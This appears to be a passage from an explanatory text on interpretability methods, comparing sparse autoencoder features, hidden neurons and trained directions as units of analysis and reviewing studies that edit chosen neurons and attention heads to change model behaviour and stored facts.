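Different random starts or sparsity settings can also produce different features. One concept may split into several narrow features, or a general feature may fail to activate in cases where a more specific one activates instead. Arora and colleagues point out that such failures can make the features themselves polysemantic.

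Readable features may also have no causal role. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) studies autoencoders for models of simple artificial languages. The autoencoders found meaningful features, but the set they found depended on assumptions built into the training, and intervening on the features did not have the intended effects. A training objective that accounted for causal effects worked better in this setting.

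Tracing a computation through an MLP is also difficult. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) explains that a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a path from one feature to the next can involve most of the layer. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the whole MLP with a wider one in which few units are active at once. The path then involves fewer units, but the researcher is studying an imitation of the layer.

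### Features and plain coordinates compared

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares these units on the same tests. Its causal-variable track measures how well a method can find a named concept inside a model. In one task the concept is whether an addition carries a one. The model receives "17+25=", and the researcher takes the part of its activations thought to hold the carry and replaces it with the value from "30+47=", where nothing carries. If that part does hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

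The benchmark compares five kinds of replacement. The simplest swaps the whole vector. Three others swap only the plain coordinates, autoencoder features or principal components selected by a trained mask, much like Davies and colleagues'. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The fifth, distributed alignment search, trains perpendicular directions to make the swaps succeed. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers. It omits principal components, which scored below plain coordinates on all five concepts.

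| Concept | Whole vector | Chosen coordinates | Chosen autoencoder features | Trained directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer (multiple choice about colours) | 46 | 66 | 58 | 77 |
| The right answer itself (same questions) | 77 | 86 | 80 | 94 |
| Continent of a city | 53 | 68 | 64 | 75 |
| Country of a city | 47 | 53 | 50 | 58 |
| Carrying a one | 35 | 47 | 38 | 54 |

The trained directions scored highest in every row, and the autoencoder features never beat the plain coordinates. Features also had lower average scores in Gemma-2 2B, though sometimes by only a point or two, and at the best layer they were one point ahead for three concepts. Some of the scores also mean less than they seem to, because about half the swaps in the city tasks should leave the answer unchanged, so an intervention that did nothing would score around 50.

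The success of the trained directions supports the view that concepts often don't line up with coordinates. It is also the least surprising result, because only that method could fit its units to the concept. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for methods that learn their units without fitting them to the concept.

The result counts against autoencoders, but only for concepts specified in advance, and the main attraction of an autoencoder is that it can be used to find concepts nobody specified. The table is also weak evidence about single hidden neurons, because the benchmark calls any coordinate a neuron, these coordinates came mostly from the residual stream, and the mask could choose many of them at once. Still, it is striking that the coordinates did so well, since there is no special reason to expect them to be natural units.

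None of the methods did well on carrying, and the scores for Gemma-2 were no better than chance. These models may not have the concept, or may store it in a form that isn't a direction. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on later entries to the benchmark, found that methods with nonlinear components substantially improved results on this track. But the more flexible a method is, the more easily it can learn the concept on its own instead of finding it in the model. A control with a concept that the model can't be using would help distinguish the two cases.

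### Sparse circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early because they tested the wrong ones. Earlier studies compared autoencoder features with MLP output coordinates. Their study used hidden neurons, which are more plausible as natural axes.

They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B with four sentence types, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each type, they scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring units and tested them on 40 new pairs. They measured faithfulness by setting all the other candidate units to their mean values:

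faithfulness = (m(chosen units only) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

Here m is the difference between the scores of the two verb forms, and "none" means that every candidate is set to its mean. Suppose m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for "none" and 3.8 for the chosen units alone. The faithfulness of the chosen units is then (3.8 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.94. The study also calculated this fraction after ablating only the chosen units. It should then be close to 0, because a high value would mean that other units can still produce much of the difference between the scores.

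Circuits of hidden neurons were about a hundred times smaller than equally faithful circuits of MLP output coordinates, which supports the argument about natural axes. Autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did when the researchers scored units with integrated gradients. The difference disappeared when they used RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect values on both measures.

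RelP changes how the gradient passes through each nonlinear step. For example, Llama's MLPs use the function x·σ(x), where σ is the S-shaped curve from the saturation example. RelP treats σ(x) as a constant, so a large effect no longer gets a low score just because the curve is flat at that point. It also holds the attention weights constant, so a neuron's score leaves out its effect on where later heads attend. These changes affect only the scoring, and the final tests ran on the original model.

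The finding held in two Gemma 2 models and when the researchers scored units without matched pairs. It shows that a few hidden neurons can be enough for a behaviour, but not that each neuron has one meaning. In the worked case, two neurons reproduce the cooking concept perfectly, but they also carry French and dates. These MLP tests did not include attention heads as candidates, so 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

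### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A second experiment examined what the neurons in a circuit represent. Arora and colleagues gave the chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" This question takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had earlier used transcoders that span several layers to find groups of features for these steps in another model.

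For the Dallas question, the scoring method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 whose descriptions from Choi and colleagues' database seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, matching those in the earlier study. They then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's supposed role. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states.

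A single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. Huang and colleagues found much weaker evidence for individual neurons as causal units when they tried to change answers about years, because no single neuron was enough.

The neat grouping is weaker evidence than the interventions because the researchers kept fewer than a tenth of the neurons, chose them by their descriptions, and excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. Some of the 23 neurons also do more than their group's name suggests. For example, the database describes one neuron in the "say Austin" group as responding to words ending in "un".

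Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and it has even more connections. In the agreement task, they started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness. Their later system, ADAG, groups and describes neurons automatically. This leaves less for a person to read, but the explanation then depends on the quality of the descriptions.

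Newer architectures may favour sparse neurons. Gated MLPs may let a layer hold more concepts without activating more neurons at once, and mixture-of-experts models enforce a kind of sparsity directly by sending each token through only some of their MLPs. If so, pessimism about neurons based on older models may be partly out of date.

### Training models with few connections

Designers can also train a model so that its neurons are easier to interpret. In late 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues described small OpenAI models, trained on Python code, in which nearly all the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, which left about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

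With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many coordinates uses up more of these scarce connections. Sparse weights also give the stream natural axes, because rotating it would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, and used mask training to find the smallest circuit that does each task well enough. Circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. Ablating everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, while ablating only the circuit severely reduced it.

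One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections and works in two steps.

1. Two neurons in the first MLP write two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, a head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which tells the model which mark to write.

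The second signal puts two mutually exclusive concepts on one axis, like an opposite pair in the toy networks. The mechanism's parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. Some nodes had the same meaning across all the training data, but others did not, so sparse weights reduce polysemanticity without removing it.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head detects a nested list when the average is high enough. More tokens dilute the average, so this explanation predicts that the model will close long nested lists with only one bracket. The full model did make this mistake. Predicting behaviour on new inputs is a harder test of an explanation than reproducing behaviour on the inputs the researchers used to find the circuit.

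For manual interpretation, Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The models are also very inefficient to train and run. Making the weights sparser makes the models less capable, while making a model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both capability and readability. But the researchers could not yet keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. In their LessWrong post on the work, they say their main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

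They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one by training "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations, so it has the same problem with reconstruction error. The researchers call these results preliminary.

### Choosing a unit

The best unit depends on what the researcher already knows and what she wants to do with the result.

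| Purpose | Unit to start with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find which parts of an existing model a task uses | Hidden MLP neurons and attention heads | The same units may serve other tasks |
| Follow information from one token to another | Attention heads | One head's output can carry several kinds of information |
| Test whether a model uses a concept named in advance | Directions from supervised search | The search may learn a concept that the model doesn't use |
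| Look for concepts that nobody has named | Sparse autoencoder features | Features may leave out part of the computation or have no causal role |
| Explain a mechanism down to single weights | Neurons in a model with sparse weights | The explanation may not hold for ordinary models |

Mueller and colleagues recommend starting with directions when explaining behaviour. Given the newer results, hidden neurons are also a reasonable first choice, particularly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where every neuron already has a description. Neurons are also convenient for following one model through training, since autoencoders may need retraining at each stage.

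A researcher who trains an autoencoder should repeat the experiment with hidden neurons, a comparison that Arora and colleagues found missing from recent work on circuits. If the neurons give equally small and faithful circuits, the autoencoder's features are worth using only if they are easier to understand or separate the target concept from others more cleanly.

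## Editing a model through chosen neurons and heads

A researcher who has found units that affect a behaviour can try to change the behaviour by editing those units. Mueller and colleagues point out that faithfulness then needs no separate test, because if the behaviour changes, the edit has acted on something the behaviour depends on. The hard part is changing the behaviour in every case where it should change without affecting anything else.

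### What each kind of edit changes

A hidden neuron with activation a and output weights w adds the vector a × w to the residual stream. The table shows what five edits do to that contribution.

| Edit | New contribution | Where it makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the neuron off | 0 | Tokens where the neuron was active |
| Scale its activation by s | s × a × w | Tokens where the neuron was active |
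| Fix its activation at c | c × w | Nearly every token |
| Rewrite its output weights | a × w′ | Tokens where the neuron was active |
| Fine-tune the neuron | a′ × w′ | Tokens where the neuron was active before or is now |

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on texts about Ireland and 0 elsewhere. Doubling it gives 4 on texts about Ireland and leaves it at 0 on a recipe. Fixing it at 4 pushes the model towards writing about Ireland on the recipe too, unless the researcher fixes it only at chosen tokens.

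Most edits to activations have an equivalent edit to weights. Setting w to zero switches the neuron off at every token, and doubling w has the same effect as doubling the activation. Activation edits are easier to undo and can apply to selected tokens, while weight edits stay in the model.

Fine-tuning chosen units means training only their weights and freezing the rest. This can also change when a neuron is active. In GPT-2 small, a neuron has 1,537 parameters (768 input weights, a bias and 768 output weights) and a head has about 197,000. Training ten heads adjusts nearly 2 million of the model's roughly 124 million parameters.

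### Tense, number and gender in translation

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, edited neurons in systems that translate from English. These systems were recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and predate the transformer. A neuron here is one of the 500 coordinates that the top layer of the encoder, the half that reads the sentence, produces for each word.

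For each grammatical property, they looked for neurons whose activations at an English word best predicted that property in the translated word. They then overwrote those neurons at the words they wanted to change:

new activation = μ_target + β(μ_target − μ_current)

Here μ_target and μ_current are the neuron's average activations for the wanted and the present value of the property. If a tense neuron averages −0.2 on the past and 0.3 on the present, β = 0 sets it to 0.3 and β = 1 overshoots to 0.8. (The paper defines the two means the other way round, so β would have to be negative to move towards the target.)

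The table gives the best results for translation into Spanish.

| Change | Neurons edited | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Editing the tense neuron nearly always had some effect. When the edit pushed past-tense words toward the present, 7% stayed in the past and 25% ended up with no tense. When it pushed present-tense words toward the past, 42% lost their tense. For gender, editing more than five neurons did not help. The researchers suspect that the network spreads number and gender over more neurons than tense.

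Success here means only that the translated word has the wanted property. A small change to one number neuron turned "Las partes interesadas" ("the interested parties") into the correct singular, "La parte interesada". A larger change gave "Gran útil", which is singular but means nothing. A gender edit replaced "partes" with the masculine "partidos", which usually means political parties. Overall translation quality suffered less, falling at the best setting for tense by about 2 points on BLEU, a 100-point score for overlap with human translations.

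### Removing trees and adding doors

The same year, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) edited generative adversarial networks, which turn random numbers into realistic images, in *GAN Dissection*. David Bau led this study, and Anthony Bau led the translation study. A unit in these networks is a filter with one activation at each position of a coarse grid, so a researcher can edit the unit in just one part of the image.

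For each kind of object, they trained a mask over the 512 units of a layer to give more weight to units that made the object appear when forced on and disappear when forced off. They then switched off the top 20. In images of conference rooms, this removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs mostly shrank. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms.

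The researchers suggest that the network treats chairs as essential to a conference room and windows as essential to a bedroom. Alternatively, 20 units may have been too few. In one living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas, so switching off 20 would leave most of them working.

In a follow-up on church scenes, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. This removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 images, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

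They also forced 20 door units to high values at one location. On a building, this usually produced a door that suited the building in size and style. The same values produced almost nothing on a tree or in the sky. Later layers can therefore cancel an edit that doesn't fit the rest of the image.

The 2018 study also used these edits to repair flawed images. A person could find, in about ten minutes, 20 units that caused visible flaws. Switching them off improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random units. The realism test used images that strongly activated the faulty units, so the gain on an average image is probably smaller.

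### Finding knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) tried to edit single facts in BERT-base, a language model that fills in missing words and has 36,864 hidden neurons. They looked for the neurons for a fact such as "Dublin is the capital of Ireland" as follows.

1. Write several prompts that express the fact and leave out the answer, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank.
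2. Score each hidden neuron's effect on the right answer's probability with integrated gradients, using 20 steps from zero to the neuron's normal activation at the blank.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score above a fifth of the highest score.
4. Keep only the neurons that recur in most of the prompts. This should remove neurons that respond to one particular wording.

The method found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The researchers adjusted the cutoff in step 4 until each relation averaged between two and five neurons, so this number isn't evidence that BERT uses about four neurons for a fact. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

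Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the researchers chose neurons by activation alone, switching them off lowered the probability by only 1.5%. The fact's neurons clearly affect the answer, but a 29% drop takes a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, so the right answer may still be the most probable one.

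It is less clear that these neurons represent the whole fact. They were far more active on web texts that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin, with "Dublin" blanked out, than on texts that mentioned only Ireland, with a random word blanked out. But a neuron that simply promotes the word "Dublin" would show the same difference. The researchers' examples are better evidence, though they cover only three facts. The two neurons for this fact had an average activation of about 6 on sentences that call Dublin the capital, and 1.27 or lower on sentences that mention both places but not the relation.

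### Rewriting and erasing facts

To change a fact, Dai and colleagues rewrote the output weights of its neurons:

w′ = w − t + 8t′

Here t and t′ are the word embeddings of the old and new answers. After the edit, the neuron makes the model more likely to give the new answer whenever it is active. To limit side effects, the method excluded neurons shared by 10% or more of the facts with the same relation. The experiment covered ten facts for each of 34 relations.

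| Result of the edit | Knowledge neurons | Equal number of random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The old answer is no longer the top prediction | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| The new answer is the top prediction | 34.4% | 0.0% |

So the edit failed about two times in three. The random neurons are also a weak control. If a neuron's activation is near zero at the blank, changing its output weights has little effect. Random neurons with activations similar to those of the chosen neurons would have been a stronger control.

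They also tried to erase whole relations that can reveal personal information. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that recurred most often across its facts and set their output weights to zero. They measured the effect using perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

| Relation erased | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change for other relations |
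|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Place of work | 58.0 | 140.0 | +10.1% |

The edit is fairly selective, but "erasing" overstates its effect. For citizenship, the typical probability of the right answer fell only from about 1 in 28 to 1 in 38. For places of birth and occupations, BERT gave the right answers little probability even before the edit. The researchers present both kinds of edit as a proof of concept.

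### Whether the neurons store knowledge

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "several", and of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't have to. The researchers concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

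These edits changed the model's choice between a right and a wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues (2023), who tested the knowledge-neuron method on two other models and two collections of facts. The edits produced the new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases.

The low success rates are a stronger objection than the existence of grammar neurons. MLP layers could hold both facts and grammar, so finding one doesn't rule out the other. And when a model almost always chooses the right form, switching off a neuron or two may fail to reverse that choice only because other neurons also support it.

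Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method by Meng and others (2022) that changes the weights of a whole middle MLP layer instead of chosen neurons. ROME produced the new answer at least 96% of the time in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B. But the edits often failed to carry over to reversed questions or synonyms. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

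Yao and others had found a similar gap. Edits carried over to simple paraphrases about 90% of the time but to the consequences of the new fact only about 50% of the time. For example, if an edit changes a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also say that he studied in Boston rather than Dublin.

Niu and colleagues conclude from such failures that MLP neurons store patterns of word use, not knowledge. Part of that dispute is about what to call knowledge, but the failures matter to someone who wants to edit a model either way. A fair test would also check whether the unedited model can answer the reversed question for facts it learned in training. If it often can't, the failure is due to the model as much as to the edit.

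### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Hase and others (2023) question whether locating a fact in a model helps with editing it. ROME's designers had chosen where to edit by causal tracing. They added noise to the name of the subject, restored the model's internal states one at a time, and looked for the states that brought back the right answer. Hase and others found that where tracing locates a fact doesn't predict where an edit works best.

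For example, suppose layer 6 retrieves "Ottawa" and adds it to the residual stream, and later layers only pass it on. Tracing would identify layer 6, but an edit at layer 9 that subtracts "Ottawa" and adds "Rome" would change the answer just as well. Layer 6 might be a worse place to edit if the same neurons there also retrieve many other facts.

Niu and colleagues agree that tracing is unreliable. Meng and others had described middle MLPs as recalling a fact and later attention layers as copying it to the output. Niu and colleagues did not find this pattern for grammar, or for many of the facts they traced. But they reject the broader conclusion that understanding a mechanism may not help to control it. They think the edits fail because they change only MLPs. They argue that researchers would do better to work out the whole circuit, including its attention heads, but they did not demonstrate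 an edit made this way.

Arora and colleagues traced a circuit to find a neuron, then used it to switch a model's answers from a state's capital to the state. This gives their view some support, but the edit doesn't change the stored fact. To answer Hase and others, one would also have to show that editing neurons chosen by tracing works better than editing neurons chosen without it.

### Editing attention heads

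A researcher can switch a head off, scale its output or fine-tune its weights, as with a neuron. Because a head's output is a vector, she can also shift it by adding c × d, where d is a direction in the head's output and c sets the strength. If W_O maps the head's output into the residual stream and u_t scores token t, the direct effect is

change in the logit of t ≈ c × (u_t · W_O d)

If u_t · W_O d is 0.05, a shift with c = 10 raises the logit by about 0.5. Li and others (2023) shifted a few selected heads in this way to make a model's answers more truthful. The edit acts only through the chosen heads, and what it changes depends on the direction of the shift. Switching the heads off would instead remove their entire output.

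Fine-tuning can target one part of what a head does. Training only the query and key weights changes which tokens the head attends to, while training only the value and output weights changes what it passes on from them. When heads share value vectors, as in Muse Glimmer, training the value weights affects all of those heads.

Two earlier experiments suggest how well edits to heads might work. Davies and colleagues' set of nine heads and one MLP was fairly selective, but each replacement value came from a matching prompt, and an editor usually won't have one for every input. Ablating all three of Wang and colleagues' name movers barely changed the behaviour, so editing heads may have little effect.

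### Why edits spill over

Editing a polysemantic neuron affects every concept it represents. The dataset Dai and colleagues used has 27,738 facts in 34 relations, or about 816 per relation. A neuron involved in just under 10% of a relation's facts passes their filter, so editing it to change one fact can still affect about 80 others. If a researcher uses such a neuron to change Ireland's capital to Paris, the edit will also push the model's answers for other countries' capitals towards Paris. The filter also doesn't account for anything the neuron does outside these relations.

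If other units compensate for part of an edit, the researcher may edit more units or make the change larger, and both increase the side effects. In Bau and colleagues' translation example, the larger change kept the noun phrase singular but lost its meaning.

### Neurons and directions compared

A researcher can steer the model by adding a vector to its activations along a chosen direction instead of editing units. Mueller and colleagues cite several recent studies in which steering along directions was more effective and more precise than steering with individual coordinates.

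Geometry may explain why editing a single neuron can disturb other concepts more than editing many neurons together. Suppose a concept's direction has a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons. To raise the concept's reading by 1, we can raise every neuron by 0.1 or raise one neuron by 10. Suppose a second concept uses the same neurons, with weights of 0.1 on half of them and -0.1 on the other half. Raising all 100 neurons leaves the second concept's reading unchanged because the effects cancel, but raising one neuron by 10 changes it by 1, as much as it changes the first concept's reading.

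If only one neuron represents a concept, the two edits are the same. Steering can also have side effects when directions overlap, as the French and cooking directions did in the earlier two-neuron example.

A fair comparison must also give both methods the same data. Researchers usually fit a direction to examples of the behaviour, but they may pick neurons from a ranking and switch them off, so part of the direction's advantage may come from the fitting. Mueller and colleagues advise that if several kinds of unit do equally well in tests, the best choice is probably the one that changes the least of the model and works on the widest range of inputs.

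### Testing an edit

The table uses the example of changing Canada's capital to Rome.

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | "The capital of Canada is" |
| Paraphrase | "Canada's capital city is" |
| Consequence | "Ottawa is the capital of" |
| Similar facts | "The capital of Australia is" |
| Unrelated abilities | Grammar, arithmetic and prediction of ordinary text |
| Random units | The same edit to equally many units with similar activations |
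| Simpler methods | Fine-tuning on the new fact, or stating it in the prompt |

An average over unrelated abilities can hide damage. Bau and colleagues also edited a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing the 20 units that mattered most for ski resorts cut its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all scenes fell by only 0.7 points, from 53.3% to 52.6%, but that is about 255 of the 36,500 test images. Only 100 test images show ski resorts, so roughly 150 or more of the extra errors must be on other scenes. Reporting accuracy for each scene separately would show where it fell.

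Whether an edit counts as a success can depend on the measure. Jeoung and Diesner retrained GPT-2 on text with gendered words swapped. On one test of stereotypes, the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped version fell from 56.9% to 55.0%, where 50% means no preference. On part of another test, which measures how closely male and female names are associated with topics such as family and science, the bias rose from almost nothing (−0.02) to a large effect (0.86). They changed the whole model, but an edit to a few units could also give contradictory results.

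Comparing an edit with simpler methods shows whether the search for units was worth the effort. Dai and colleagues compared their edits with edits to random neurons but not with ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact. Their results therefore show that the choice of neurons matters, but not that editing neurons is a good way to change a fact. For models that follow instructions, a prompt is an even simpler baseline. If telling the model that Rome is now Canada's capital works as well as an edit, the edit still has the advantage of not needing to be repeated in every prompt, but it can also do damage that a prompt can't.
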